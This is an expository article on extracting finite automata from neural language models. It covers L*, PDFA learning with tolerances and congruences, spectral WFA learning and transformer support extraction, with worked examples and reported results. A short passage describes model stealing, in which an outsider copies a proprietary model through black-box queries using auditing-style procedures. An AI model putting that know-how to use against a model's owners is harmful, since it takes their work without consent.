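# Why extract a finite automaton from a language model: compression, pattern queries, verification and model stealing

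## Language models and finite automata

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, including the end of the text, after any sequence of tokens. A token is a unit of text, often a word or a piece of a word, and the finite set of all tokens is the model's alphabet. In today's large language models, a neural network with billions of parameters computes these probabilities, and nobody can tell from the parameters how likely a given kind of text is. A finite automaton is much simpler. It has a fixed list of states and moves between them as it reads a string, and its later behaviour depends only on its current state. Extraction means building an automaton that approximates a trained network, either by querying the network or by using its internal states. The automaton allows exact calculations that the network does not, though how reliable the results are depends on the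 purpose.

### Strings and their probabilities

Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, a set of lecture notes, write the probability of a whole string as a product of next-token probabilities, with the probability of stopping as the last factor:

p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) ⋯ p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁) · p(end | w₁…wₙ)

To generate text, a program draws a token from the current distribution, appends it, and repeats until it draws the end symbol. The definition does not guarantee that generation ever stops. The lecture notes give the example of a coin whose first toss is fair. After heads, every later toss is also heads, while after tails, the coin either shows tails again or ends the sequence, with equal probability. The endless run of heads therefore has probability 1/2, so the probabilities of all finite strings add up to only 1/2.

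Ordinary sampling settings can cause the same leak. *Analyzing Constrained LLM Through PDFA-Learning* (Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a small model over the symbols a and b that always stops eventually. Its strings begin with b with probability 0.7. After an initial b, each step ends the string with probability 0.2, which is lower than the probability of either symbol. A sampler that keeps only the two most likely options therefore never ends a string that begins with b, so finite strings have a total probability of 0.3.

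### Deterministic, probabilistic and weighted automata

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states, including a start state, and exactly one next state for each state and symbol. Some states are accepting, and the DFA accepts a string if reading it from the start state ends in an accepting state. For example, a DFA that reads strings of a's and b's can have two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", stays in the same state when it reads an a, and switches states when it reads a b. If only "even" is accepting, the DFA accepts exactly the strings with an even number of b's, whatever their length. Non-deterministic finite automata allow several next states for the same state and symbol, but they recognise the same sets of strings as DFAs because each can be converted into an equivalent DFA.

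A DFA accepts or rejects complete strings, whereas a language model assigns each prefix a probability distribution over the next token, so an automaton needs probabilities to approximate a language model. *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) treats string acceptors and language models as two different kinds of function and finds that theorems about one often, but not always, carry over to the other.

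A probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA) is a DFA whose every state carries a probability distribution over the next symbol and the end of the string. All worked calculations in what follows use this one, which has two states and starts in q0:

| State | a | b | end |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | 0.5, stay in q0 | 0.3, go to q1 | 0.2 |
| q1 | 0.4, go to q0 | 0.1, stay in q1 | 0.5 |

The string "ab" takes the automaton from q0 back to q0 and then to q1, where it stops, so its probability is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.075. The automaton is in q1 exactly when the last symbol was b, so this PDFA is a bigram model, a table of next-symbol probabilities given the previous symbol. Other PDFAs can track whether the number of b's so far is even and make the next-symbol distribution depend on it. No table over the last few symbols can do this, because the count includes b's arbitrarily far back.

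In a weighted finite automaton (WFA), states and transitions carry numbers, and several paths may read the same string. The weight of a path is the product of the numbers along it, including an initial weight for the state where it begins and a final weight for the state where it ends. The string's value is the sum over its paths. Matrices do this bookkeeping. Let α be the row of initial weights and β the column of final weights, and for each symbol x let M(x) be the matrix whose entry in row q and column r is the weight of moving from q to r on x. Then

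value(w₁w₂…wₙ) = α · M(w₁) · M(w₂) ⋯ M(wₙ) · β

In the two-state example, α is (1, 0) and β is (0.2, 0.5). M(a) has the rows (0.5, 0) and (0.4, 0), and M(b) has the rows (0, 0.3) and (0, 0.1). For the string "ab", multiplying from left to right gives (0.5, 0), then (0, 0.15), and finally 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075, as before. In a PDFA, each row of each M(x) has at most one non-zero entry, so each string has at most one path.

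A hidden Markov model (HMM) lies between the two. It moves between unseen states at random and emits a symbol at each step. If each state also has a stopping probability, the HMM is a WFA with non-negative weights. The weight of moving from q to r on x is the probability of emitting x in q times the probability of moving from q to r. An observer who has read the string so far knows only a probability distribution over the current state.

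That uncertainty makes it possible to define distributions that no PDFA can. Suppose a model flips a fair coin at the start and then emits only a's, continuing at each step with probability 0.2 after heads and 0.8 after tails. Two states are enough to describe this model. The probability that the string ends next is 0.5 at the start, 0.32 after one a and about 0.24 after two. It keeps falling towards 0.2 without ever repeating a value, so a PDFA would need a new state for every length, and no PDFA has infinitely many states.

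WFAs with negative weights are more general still, but they need not define a probability distribution. Agarwal and Thakkar (2026), in *Localising Stochasticity in Weighted Automata*, give an automaton with a single state, a loop of weight 2 on the symbol a and a final weight of −1. The outgoing and final weights sum to 1, as in a probabilistic automaton, but the value of "a" is −2, that of "aa" is −4, and the sum over all strings diverges. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, extract PDFAs, which are deterministic and probabilistic by construction, partly because a method that extracts general WFAs can return one that does not define a distribution.

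### What one can compute on an automaton

The gain from a finite list of states shows first in sums over infinitely many strings. Write x₀ for the total probability of all finite strings that the example can produce from q0, and x₁ for the same total from q1. From q0 the automaton either ends, or emits an a and is back in q0, or emits a b and is in q1, and the same reasoning applies to q1:

x₀ = 0.2 + 0.5 x₀ + 0.3 x₁

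x₁ = 0.5 + 0.4 x₀ + 0.1 x₁

The only solution is x₀ = x₁ = 1, so the probabilities of all finite strings sum to 1. Solving two linear equations gives this infinite sum exactly, while adding up the strings' probabilities approaches it slowly. The 31 strings of at most four symbols have a total probability of 0.81, and each further length adds about 0.7 times as much as the length before it.

The general form of the total is α (I − T)⁻¹ β, where T is the sum of the matrices M(x) over all symbols and I is the identity matrix. The inverse stands for the series I + T + T² + …, whose terms add up the weights of the paths of length zero, one, two and so on. Agarwal and Thakkar prove that an automaton with non-negative weights and no useless states has a finite total exactly when the largest absolute eigenvalue of T is below 1. In the example the eigenvalues are 0.7 and −0.1, so the total is finite.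 For probabilistic automata, Cotterell and colleagues add a test that needs no arithmetic: the total is 1 if and only if every reachable state has a path to an end, which is not true of the coin stuck on heads.

Solving the equations takes time that grows with the cube of the number of states. Solving them is fast for two states but can be too slow for an n-gram model, a table over the previous n − 1 symbols, because its number of states grows exponentially with n.

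A second operation, the product, combines the conditions of two automata by running both on the same string at once. Each state of the product automaton is a pair of states, one from each automaton. Pairing the two-state example with the DFA for an even number of b's gives four states, such as "q0, even so far". The transitions keep the PDFA's probabilities, and a string counts only if it ends in an "even" pair. Solving four linear equations then gives a probability of about 0.552 that the model produces a string with an even number of b's.

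The weights in this product no longer sum to 1 at each state, because it excludes strings with an odd number of b's. Multiplying each transition weight by the total weight obtainable from its target state, and dividing by the total obtainable from its source state, corrects this. Agarwal and Thakkar show that this works, without adding states, for every automaton with non-negative weights and a finite total, once useless states are removed. The result is a language model for text that meets the condition. In the example, the probability of ending at once rises from 0.2 to 0.36, the probability of starting with b falls from 0.3 to 0.14, and the probability of starting with a stays at 0.5.

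A DFA can also run beside a neural network and block tokens as the network generates them. Carrasco and colleagues do this with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Blocking tokens doesn't give the total probability of all the strings that pass, because the equations for that sum need a finite list of states for both the DFA and the language model.

Minimisation merges equivalent states, which leaves the string probabilities unchanged. Two states of a PDFA are equivalent if every continuation leads to the same distributions from both. A table of the example over the last two symbols would have seven contexts (the empty one, a, b, aa, ab, ba and bb). Minimisation merges the three that end in b into q1 and the other four into q0. The smallest PDFA for a given distribution is unique up to the names of its states, as *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* (2024) notes, so its size depends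 only on the distribution. For WFAs, the minimum number of states is the rank of the Hankel matrix, a table with prefixes as rows and suffixes as columns, where each entry is the model's value on the prefix followed by the suffix.

Finally, one can compare two automata on all strings. For two DFAs, one searches the product automaton for a reachable pair of states in which one accepts and the other rejects. If there is no such pair, the DFAs are equivalent. Two WFAs with m and n states agree on all strings if they agree on those of length at most m + n − 1. This is because their state vectors, placed side by side, lie in a space of m + n dimensions, and if adding one more symbol gives no new direction, longer strings won't give one either. Checking whether another two-state automaton defines the same distribution as the example therefore requires only the fifteen strings of length at most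 3.

Such searches can also check what may follow a given string. *Transducing Language Models* (2026) concerns language models whose output passes through a fixed rewriting rule. It uses a breadth-first search over a DFA's states to decide whether every continuation of a string satisfies the condition the DFA encodes.

No comparable shortcut exists for a network that one can only query. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out that soundly checking a property on all strings up to a given length requires, in the worst case, querying every one of them. With an alphabet of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of length ten.

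### What each purpose asks of the automaton

To compress a language model, people replace the network with an automaton that supplies the next-token distributions. Each token then requires a table lookup and a change of state. These distributions should stay close to the network's on average over the text that users write, so a poor distribution after a prefix that almost never occurs does little harm. An early form of this comes from speech recognition, where researchers were converting neural language models into back-off models (n-gram tables that fall back on shorter contexts) by 2014. *Approximating probabilistic models as weighted finite automata* (2019) cites that work.

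A pattern query computes the total probability of a set of strings, such as all texts in which a certain phrase precedes a certain word. The analyst writes the pattern as a DFA, forms its product with the extracted automaton and solves the resulting equations. Matching the language model closely on each token gives less assurance here than it does for compression, because small errors multiply along a string and then add up over all matching strings. Rare patterns are the hardest case, because an error that is negligible relative to the whole distribution may be larger than the pattern's probability. The same product can also steer generation towards text that fits the pattern. For that use, the relative probabilities of matching the pattern from different states matter more than their absolute values.

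Verification tries to show that a network never produces a certain kind of string, or does so with at most a given probability. The proof, however, is about the extracted automaton, which stands in for the network. A difference on a single string can make the claim false for the network, so verification needs a bound on the disagreement as well as a good fit. Agarwal and colleagues propose a statistical test that uses only sampled outputs and checks, with a chosen confidence, whether a model's distribution lies within a tolerance ε of some WFA, where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all strings. If it does, the probabilities that the model and that WFA assign to any set of strings differ by at most ε/2. This bound can help support a claim that something happens less than one time in a hundred, but not a claim that it never happens, because the automaton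 may assign zero probability to forbidden strings that the network produces with a total probability of ε/2.

In model stealing, an outsider reproduces all or part of a model from its answers to queries, without access to its weights. Agarwal and colleagues cite as an advantage of their test that it applies to proprietary models with inaccessible parameters, and the PDFA algorithm of Weiss and colleagues also treats the language model as a black box. An auditor and a copyist can therefore use much the same procedure. The copyist needs the copy to behave like the original on the inputs of interest, and the queries to cost less than training a model independently, but doesn't need a proof or readable states.

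### From recurrent networks to transformers

Automaton extraction began with recurrent neural networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and update a vector of numbers, the state vector, at each step. *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2022) traces the idea to Cleeremans and colleagues. They observed in 1989 that when a simple recurrent network is trained on a regular language (one that some DFA recognises), its state vectors form clusters resembling the states of a DFA. In 1996 Omlin and Giles turned this into an extraction method. They cut each dimension of the state vector into equal intervals, treated each resulting cell as a state, and followed the network from cell to cell to find the transitions. With two intervals per dimension, their networks of eight hidden values have 256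 cells, but a network with a thousand hidden values would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Later researchers clustered sampled state vectors instead, which kept the automata small but still fixed the grouping before extraction began.

Query-based extraction dates from 2018, when Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav used a trained network as the teacher for L*. This algorithm, which Angluin published in 1987, learns a DFA by asking about single strings and proposing whole automata. To judge a proposed automaton, the researchers compared it with a coarse abstraction of the network, an automaton that treats regions of the network's state space as single states. When the two disagreed on a string, the researchers ran the network on it to see which was wrong. If the proposal was wrong, L* received the string as a counterexample, and if the abstraction was wrong, they divided its regions more finely. Some networks with perfect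 scores on their training and test data yielded large, untidy automata for languages that a small DFA describes, and the method found strings that these networks misclassified. In the same year, Mayr and Yovine published another approach to learning regular languages from neural networks. The 2019 algorithm for PDFAs extended L* from yes-or-no classifiers to language models.

After the experiments, Svete and Cotterell (2023) proved in *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* that simple recurrent language models are equivalent to a subclass of probabilistic finite automata. An exact automaton therefore exists in principle for this architecture, though it may be large.

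In 2023 Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig published a testing-based method for extracting automata from both recurrent networks and transformers, the architecture behind current large language models. In 2024 Carrasco and colleagues learned PDFAs from GPT-2, using a guide automaton to restrict its output to a handful of phrases, including the subjects that "the man" or "the woman" had trained in. The 2026 construction by Agarwal and colleagues covers a one-layer transformer. Its abstract calls the work the first formal bridge between modern neural sequence models and automata theory. Svete and Cotterell's earlier theorem makes that claim too strong, although the theorem covers recurrent networks rather than transformers.

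## How an automaton is obtained from a language model

Building a deterministic automaton requires deciding which prefixes lead to the same state. Two prefixes can share a state if every continuation has the same probability after both. Nobody can check this directly for a network, because there are infinitely many prefixes and continuations, and the network's distributions after two different prefixes are almost never exactly equal. Extraction methods differ in which strings they examine and how large a difference they ignore.

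For the two-state example the check is easy. Suppose an analyst cannot see the automaton but can ask for the next-symbol distribution after any prefix. Five queries are enough:

| Prefix | a | b | end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| a | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| ba | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| bb | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Only two distributions occur. If we assume that equal distributions mean equal states, the empty string can represent q0 and b can represent q1. The row for a shows that reading an a in q0 leads back to q0, and the rows for ba and bb give the transitions out of q1, which completes the original automaton.

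The assumption can fail. Consider a model that agrees with the example everywhere except after ten a's and a b, where it always stops. The five answers stay the same, so the automaton does too. Sampling may not reveal the error either. A string sampled from the model begins with ten a's and a b with probability 0.5¹⁰ × 0.3, or about 0.0003, so there is an 86% chance that a sample of 500 contains no such string. A dependable method has to compare prefixes on longer continuations as well as on the next symbol, and search for strings on which the automaton is wrong.

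### Angluin's L*

L* does both systematically for DFAs. It keeps a table with prefixes as rows and suffixes as columns, and each entry records whether the language contains the prefix followed by the suffix. Some of the prefixes represent states, and the remaining rows are their extensions by one symbol. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with the empty string as the only state prefix and the only suffix, and fill in the table with membership queries.
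2. If the row of an extension differs from the rows of all state prefixes, make it a state prefix too and add its own extensions. Repeat until every extension matches a state prefix.
3. If two state prefixes have the same row but their extensions by some symbol x do not, add a column that separates them: x followed by the suffix on which the extended rows disagree.
4. Create one state for each distinct row. Reading x in the state of prefix p leads to the state whose row matches that of px.
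5. Submit this DFA in an equivalence query. If a counterexample comes back, add its prefixes to the rows and return to step 2.

The language of strings with an even number of b's contains the empty string and a but not b, so b becomes a second state prefix. It contains bb but not ba, and the rows for both strings match existing ones. The DFA is complete after five membership queries, on the same five prefixes as before.

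L* adds a state only when some suffix separates it from all the others, so it never builds more states than the smallest DFA for the language has. Each counterexample leads to at least one new state, so the number of counterexamples is limited too. With n state prefixes, m suffixes and k symbols, filling the table takes up to n · m · (k + 1) membership queries. For a hundred states and ten suffixes, that is 3,000 queries over the alphabet {a, b} but about 50 million over 50,000 tokens. Running a network on a string answers a membership query, but there is no comparably simple way to answer an equivalence query.

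### Searching a recurrent network for counterexamples

In 2018 Weiss and colleagues answered equivalence queries for recurrent classifiers by comparing the proposed DFA with an abstraction of the network's state space. The abstraction starts as a single region containing every state vector. A program explores the DFA and the abstraction in parallel, one symbol at a time, and records which DFA state it is in whenever it enters a region. Any string it finds that the network and the DFA classify differently is a counterexample.

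The program may also enter the same region in two different DFA states. Since L* proposes minimal DFAs, some suffix leads to acceptance from one of these states and to rejection from the other. The program appends this suffix to the two strings that led into the region and runs the network on both. If the network and the DFA classify either extended string differently, that string is a counterexample for L*. If they classify both the same way, the region contains two state vectors that behave differently, and the program splits it. It draws the boundary with a support vector machine, a classifier that separates points with as wide a margin as possible, and each such split adds just one region.

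The first split cuts the space along the ten dimensions with the largest differences, creating up to 1,024 regions. It is more aggressive than later splits because the search would otherwise tend to accept tiny, wrong DFAs. For the same reason, the user supplies one string that the network accepts and one that it rejects.

Every counterexample is genuine because the network has classified it, so every state in the final DFA reflects a real distinction in the network's behaviour. However, the DFA may miss some distinctions. If the exploration ends without a conflict, the DFA matches the abstraction, but the network may still differ from both.

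The method recovered the correct DFA in under two seconds from each of seven networks trained on the Tomita grammars, a standard set of regular languages over 0 and 1 whose DFAs have at most five states. For random ten-state languages over three letters, most extracted DFAs had ten or eleven states. They agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of test strings at every length tested, up to 1,000 symbols. On the same networks, Omlin and Giles's equal-interval method often produced more than 60,000 states and still had not completed a DFA after 1,000 seconds.

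Balanced brackets are a harder test because no DFA recognises them at every depth. With each counterexample, the extracted DFA handled one more level of nesting. It reached depth 8 in 400 seconds, while random sampling for counterexamples reached only depth 2 or 3. One counterexample was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted, although it had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Another network, for simple email addresses, had perfect training and test scores but wrongly accepted "25.net". Its behaviour was too irregular for a small DFA. After three minutes, L* proposed a 134-state DFA whose accuracy on the training set was close to chance.

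### Nearly equal distributions

For language models, the table entries become probabilities. If L* compared them for exact equality, it would never stop adding states, because a recurrent network can produce a new distribution after every prefix. In 2019 Weiss and colleagues therefore treated two probabilities as equal if they differ by at most a tolerance t, usually 0.1. Each entry is the probability of the suffix's last token given everything before it. The first columns are the single tokens and the end symbol, so every row begins with the next-token distribution after its prefix. Whole-string probabilities would be unsuitable as entries, because those of long strings are all close to zero and the tolerance would treat them as equal.

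A tolerance complicates the grouping of rows into states. With t = 0.1, a probability of 0.38 matches both 0.30 and 0.46, but these two do not match each other. The algorithm first forms provisional clusters of similar rows and splits any cluster whose members move to different clusters on the same token. It then splits clusters until all members match one another, and finally checks the transitions again, because the extra splits may have upset them. For each cluster and token x, the PDFA's probability is an average over the prefixes p in the cluster:

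probability of x = Σ W(p) · P(x | p) / Σ W(p)

Here W(p) is the total probability of all strings that begin with p, so common prefixes count for more.

An analyst can stop the algorithm at any time. The PDFA built by then gives next-token probabilities within t of the network's for every prefix in the table. For other prefixes, the only evidence of this accuracy is a check on at most 500 sampled strings and their prefixes. The algorithm can also leave out prefixes whose last token has a probability below a threshold, usually 0.01. Networks rarely learn a probability of exactly zero, and the states reached through very unlikely tokens are often meaningless. Leaving out these prefixes does little harm to compression, but it can matter for verification, which often concerns rare behaviour.

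Weiss and colleagues tested the algorithm on networks trained on three PDFAs with nine, five and four states, each of which tracks information from arbitrarily far back. It recovered the correct structure in 15 to 73 seconds. But the results depend on the settings. For one network over 20 symbols, the algorithm with t = 0.1 accepted a PDFA with a single state, whose most likely next token differed from the network's 38% of the time. With t = 0.05 and no probability threshold, it produced a PDFA with 152 states, and the rate fell to 9%.

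### A formal condition for sharing a state

In 2023 Mayr, Yovine and colleagues avoided clustering by replacing the tolerance with an equivalence, which is transitive. Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-Based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, work out the theory. Write M(u) for the model's next-token distribution after the prefix u, and choose an equivalence E between distributions. Two prefixes u and v may share a state if and only if

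M(uw) and M(vw) are E-equivalent for every string w, including the empty string.

If u and v satisfy this condition, so do ux and vx for every token x. The relation is therefore a congruence, and the transitions between states are well defined. Because E is transitive, each prefix belongs to exactly one class, and the classes are unique. The condition extends the Myhill–Nerode criterion, which tests whether two prefixes lead to the same state of a minimal DFA.

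The choice of E determines what the automaton preserves. Quantisation divides the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal intervals and treats two distributions as equivalent if each token's probability falls into the same interval in both. Other choices compare only the r most likely tokens, either ranked or as a set, or only which tokens have a non-zero probability. In the two-state example, quantisation with κ = 2 distinguishes q0 from q1 because the probability of a is 0.5 in one and 0.4 in the other. Comparing only which tokens have a non-zero probability merges the two states, since every symbol is possible in both. The 2024 study of GPT-2 combined criteria of this kind.

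The learning algorithm is L* with distributions as table entries and E-equivalence as the test for matching rows. Each state of the resulting automaton has a class of distributions, and choosing any one distribution from each state's class gives an ordinary PDFA. If the number of classes is finite, the algorithm terminates, and no PDFA equivalent to the model under E has fewer states than the result.

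An example from Carrasco and colleagues shows why tolerances are harder to work with. A model over the single symbol a continues with probability 0.4 after prefixes of certain special lengths and 0.6 after all others, and the gaps between the special lengths keep growing. With a tolerance of 0.15, a one-state automaton that continues with probability 0.5 matches the model after every prefix. But a method that groups similar prefixes would need infinitely many states, because no two prefixes of special length can share one. The continuation that takes the shorter prefix to the next special length takes the longer one to an ordinary length, where the probability differs by 0.2, which exceeds the tolerance.

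Quantisation with κ = 3 gives this model a finite number of states, because 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 all lie in the same interval. With κ = 2, a boundary separates 0.4 from 0.6, and the number of states becomes infinite again. Weiss and colleagues had rejected quantisation because it can separate nearly equal values at the edges of the intervals. The congruence makes the grouping unique, but the result still depends on where the boundaries lie.

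### Spectral learning

Some models have no finite PDFA, such as the earlier model that flips a coin and then emits only a's. On that model, query learning without a tolerance would keep adding states forever. Spectral learning instead produces a WFA, whose states need not correspond to classes of prefixes. It recovers the model from the probabilities of four strings: the empty string, a, aa and aaa.

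The method fills in a finite block of the Hankel matrix. One chooses a set of prefixes and a set of suffixes, both containing the empty string, and queries the model for

H(p, s) = value(ps) and, for each symbol x, Hₓ(p, s) = value(pxs)

A singular value decomposition then writes H as U D Vᵀ, where D is diagonal and its entries, the singular values, measure how much each direction contributes to the matrix. Keeping only the k largest leaves k columns in V and gives a WFA with k states. Let F = HV. Each row of F describes a prefix by k numbers, which serve as its state vector. The WFA is then

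α = the row of F for the empty prefix

M(x) = F⁺ Hₓ V

β = F⁺ h

where h is the column of H for the empty suffix and F⁺ is the pseudoinverse of F, which solves a system of linear equations as closely as possible. M(x) is thus the matrix that best turns the state vector of each prefix p into that of px, and β best turns a state vector into the value of the prefix itself.

For the two-state example, the empty string and b suffice as prefixes and as suffixes. H has the rows (0.2, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.015). Its rank is 2, so no truncation is needed and V can be the identity matrix. The formulas give α = (0.2, 0.15) and β = (1, 0). M(a) has the rows (0.108, 0.081) and (0.523, 0.392), and M(b) has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0.1). The product for "ab" is 0.075, which is the correct probability. These matrices define the same distribution as the original PDFA, but their entries can no longer be read as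 probabilities.

A poor choice of strings can make the method return too few states. If the strings are the empty string and *a*, instead of the empty string and *b*, the rows of H are (0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.05). The first row is twice the second, so H has rank 1 and the method returns a single state.

For a network, the singular values usually shrink gradually, so the analyst has to choose k. Truncating the decomposition at k gives the rank-k matrix with the smallest total squared error in H. Since the entries are whole-string probabilities, rare and long strings barely affect this error, and the method fits frequent, short strings better. With a thousand prefixes, a thousand suffixes and 50,000 tokens, the matrices have about 50 billion entries in total, before allowing for duplicates. Other constructions, such as the 2026 reduction of a one-layer transformer, also produce WFAs.

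Weiss and colleagues compared their PDFAs with the spectral extraction that Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian published in 2018, and with n-gram tables built from the networks' own samples. Half of the twenty test networks had learned datasets from SPiCe, a 2016 competition in predicting the next symbol. The table gives the share of positions at which the extracted model and the network disagree about the most likely next token:

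| Network's training data | Alphabet | PDFA from queries | Spectral WFA | n-gram table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-state PDFA with unbounded memory | 2 | 0% | 0% | 12.9% |
| SPiCe 2 | 10 | 8.0% | 26.3% | 27.8% |
| SPiCe 4 | 33 | 30.1% | 45.3% | 9.9% |
| SPiCe 6 | 60 | 59.3% | 70.5% | 28.5% |
| SPiCe 14 | 27 | 44.2% | 53.1% | 7.9% |

The PDFAs do best on most of the small synthetic languages but clearly worse than n-gram tables on the more realistic data, partly because of their size. For SPiCe 4, the n-gram table has 186,601 contexts, while the PDFA has 4,999 states because the researchers capped the number of prefixes at 5,000.

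### Extraction from transformers in 2024

A transformer has no state vector that it updates from one token to the next. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, studied BERT-style classifiers, which read a whole string at once and label it. In place of a state vector, they used the last layer's vector for the special token that represents the whole string. They simulated how this vector changes as the string grows, using an automaton with continuous states, and then extracted a DFA from the simulation with the 2018 method of Weiss and colleagues. They judged the result by the share of strings in a dataset that the transformer and the automaton classify alike.

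The DFA is therefore two approximations away from the transformer. Adding a token makes the transformer recompute its representation of the whole string, so the transitions exist only in the simulation. The alphabet also had only two symbols, because Zhang and colleagues used the Tomita grammars, as *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade, 2026) notes.

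### The strings that a sampler can produce

Bhattamishra and colleagues treat generative transformers as black boxes and extract a DFA, which is simpler than a PDFA. The DFA recognizes the model's support, the set of strings that the model can produce. A neural language model usually gives every string at least a tiny probability, so its full support is not very informative. In practice, samplers discard unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and min-p sampling keeps the tokens whose probability is at least a given fraction of the highest one. The truncated support contains every string whose tokens the sampler permits one after another, as long as the sampler also lets the string end there.

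With top-2 sampling, the two-state example can produce a or b in q0, and in q1 it can either produce a or end the string. Its truncated support therefore consists of the strings that end in b and never contain two b's in a row.

For each prefix of a generated string, the model's distribution shows which tokens could have come next and whether the string could have ended there. These facts are the string's next-symbol-prediction (NSP) labels. A string of N tokens over k symbols has (k + 1)(N + 1) of these labels, and a DFA's prediction for a string counts as correct only if it gets every label right.

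The labels for forbidden tokens are essential. A learner that sees only strings of 1s cannot tell whether the language consists of strings of 1s or of all strings over 0 and 1, but a label that rules out 0 eliminates the second possibility. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that any two different minimal DFAs disagree on a label of some string in the target language, if that language is nonempty. Labelled strings from the language are therefore enough, in principle, to identify its DFA.

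### Why labelled strings are not enough in practice

Even when the DFA can be identified in principle, finding it may take too long. The hardness theorem concerns DFAs of moderate size for languages of bit strings of fixed length N. If a polynomial-time algorithm could approximately learn all of these DFAs from labelled strings in the language, another polynomial-time algorithm could learn them from ordinary yes-or-no examples. Kearns and Valiant had shown that learning them from yes-or-no examples is as hard as breaking the RSA encryption scheme.

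The proof takes a DFA A for strings of N bits and constructs a language of strings of N + 1 bits. A string u followed by 1 always belongs to the new language, and u followed by 0 belongs only if A accepts u. After fewer than N bits, both bits are permitted and the string cannot end, regardless of A. After N bits, 1 is always permitted, and the label for 0 shows whether A accepts u. The labels therefore contain no more information than a yes-or-no example, and a learner that predicts them all correctly has also learned A. The new DFA needs at most N + 1 additional states.

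The theorem still applies if the learner may output something other than a DFA, such as a neural network. However, it is a worst-case result and does not show that typical languages are hard to learn. Membership queries alone don't remove the difficulty, even when each answer includes all the labels. For example, some languages require a particular ending of N/2 bits. Every prefix has a valid completion in each of these languages, so the labels for the next symbol are always the same, and the learner has to search 2^(N/2) possible endings.

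A language model can also complete a prefix of the learner's choice, and this kind of query gets round the obstacle. Algorithms for copying models use conditional queries too. Bhattamishra and colleagues build it into L*-NSP, an extension of L*. The algorithm samples a set of labelled strings, constructs a DFA as L* does, and looks for the first label that the DFA gets wrong. It then turns the mistake into a string that the DFA misclassifies:

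- If the DFA is wrong about whether a string may end after a certain prefix, that prefix is the misclassified string.
- If the DFA permits a token that the model forbids, the algorithm follows the DFA from that token to an accepting state. The DFA accepts the resulting string, but the model cannot produce it.
- If the DFA forbids a token that the model permits, the model completes the string from that token. The DFA rejects the result, although the model can produce it.

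L* uses the misclassified string to find a new state and a suffix that separates it from the others. The process repeats until the DFA agrees with all the labels in the sample.

In the top-2 example, the labels reveal an error that generated text cannot. L* first builds two states, one for the empty string and one for b. It sends bb back to the start because neither bb nor the empty string belongs to the support. This DFA accepts every string that the model generates and is also right about all their prefixes, so generated text never gives plain L* a counterexample. But the labels of the string b show that a second b cannot follow, while the DFA permits one. Continuing from bb to an accepting state gives bbb, which the DFA accepts but the model cannot produce. L* then adds a third state for all prefixes that contain bb, from which no accepting state can be reached, and the DFA is correct.

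If the support is a regular language whose smallest DFA has n states, L*-NSP finds an accurate DFA with high probability. Its running time is polynomial in n, in the length of the longest completion, and in the inverses of the permitted error and failure probability. The error is the share of strings generated by the model for which the DFA gets any label wrong. This measure is suitable for describing the model's usual output, but a string that appears once in a million samples barely affects it.

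### Errors in imperfect transformers

Bhattamishra and colleagues tested the algorithm on eleven regular languages whose smallest DFAs have between 2 and 86 states. These were six of the Tomita grammars, Parity (the strings with an odd number of 1s) and four languages of balanced brackets with a limited nesting depth. For each language, they trained an eight-layer transformer to generate strings. They sampled up to 1,000 strings of at most 80 symbols, using min-p sampling with a threshold of 0.05, and repeated the extraction ten times for each sample size.

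L*-NSP recovered the correct DFAs from well-trained transformers, often within a second for the Tomita grammars. For the bracket language with 86 states, it found 85.6 states on average with 100 strings, and all 86 in every run with 1,000 strings. L* with yes-or-no labels failed to recover any of the three bracket languages in the comparison, even with 1,000 strings.

The extraction was more revealing when the transformers were slightly wrong:

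| Language | States in the correct DFA | States extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 2 | 26 |
| Tomita 5 (even numbers of 0s and of 1s) | 4 | 28 |
| Brackets, two types, depth 2 | 8 | 189 |
| Brackets, three types, depth 3 | 41 | 87 |

All 1,000 strings that the researchers sampled from each of these transformers were correct. But L*-NSP adds a state only if a query to the transformer justifies it, so the transformer's support needs at least as many states as the extracted DFA. The researchers then used the product of the extracted DFA and the correct one to list strings on which the two differ. For Parity, the extraction took 10 seconds and listing 1,000 suspected errors took another 16, and the transformer was wrong about 987 of them. For example, a single 1 followed by ten 0s belongs to the language, but the transformer could not produce it under the sampling rule. One of the bracket transformers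 could add an unmatched closing bracket. Longer training made the transformers more reliable for every language except Parity.

Whether the method finds such errors depends on the sample. With 10 or 100 strings, every run on Parity returned the correct two-state DFA and so found no errors. With 1,000 strings, the DFAs had 18 states on average, but the spread between runs was almost as large as the average.

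The researchers also prompted two of Meta's byte-level language models, with one and seven billion parameters, to generate strings from five simple languages. They restricted the output to two symbols and a newline, and sampled 100 strings for each extraction with top-p set to 0.9. The extracted DFAs had 3 to 128 states and predicted every label correctly for 94% to 100% of new strings. For Parity, the DFA of the intended language predicted every label correctly for none of the smaller model's strings and 2.7% of the larger model's, so neither model's support was close to the language in the prompt.

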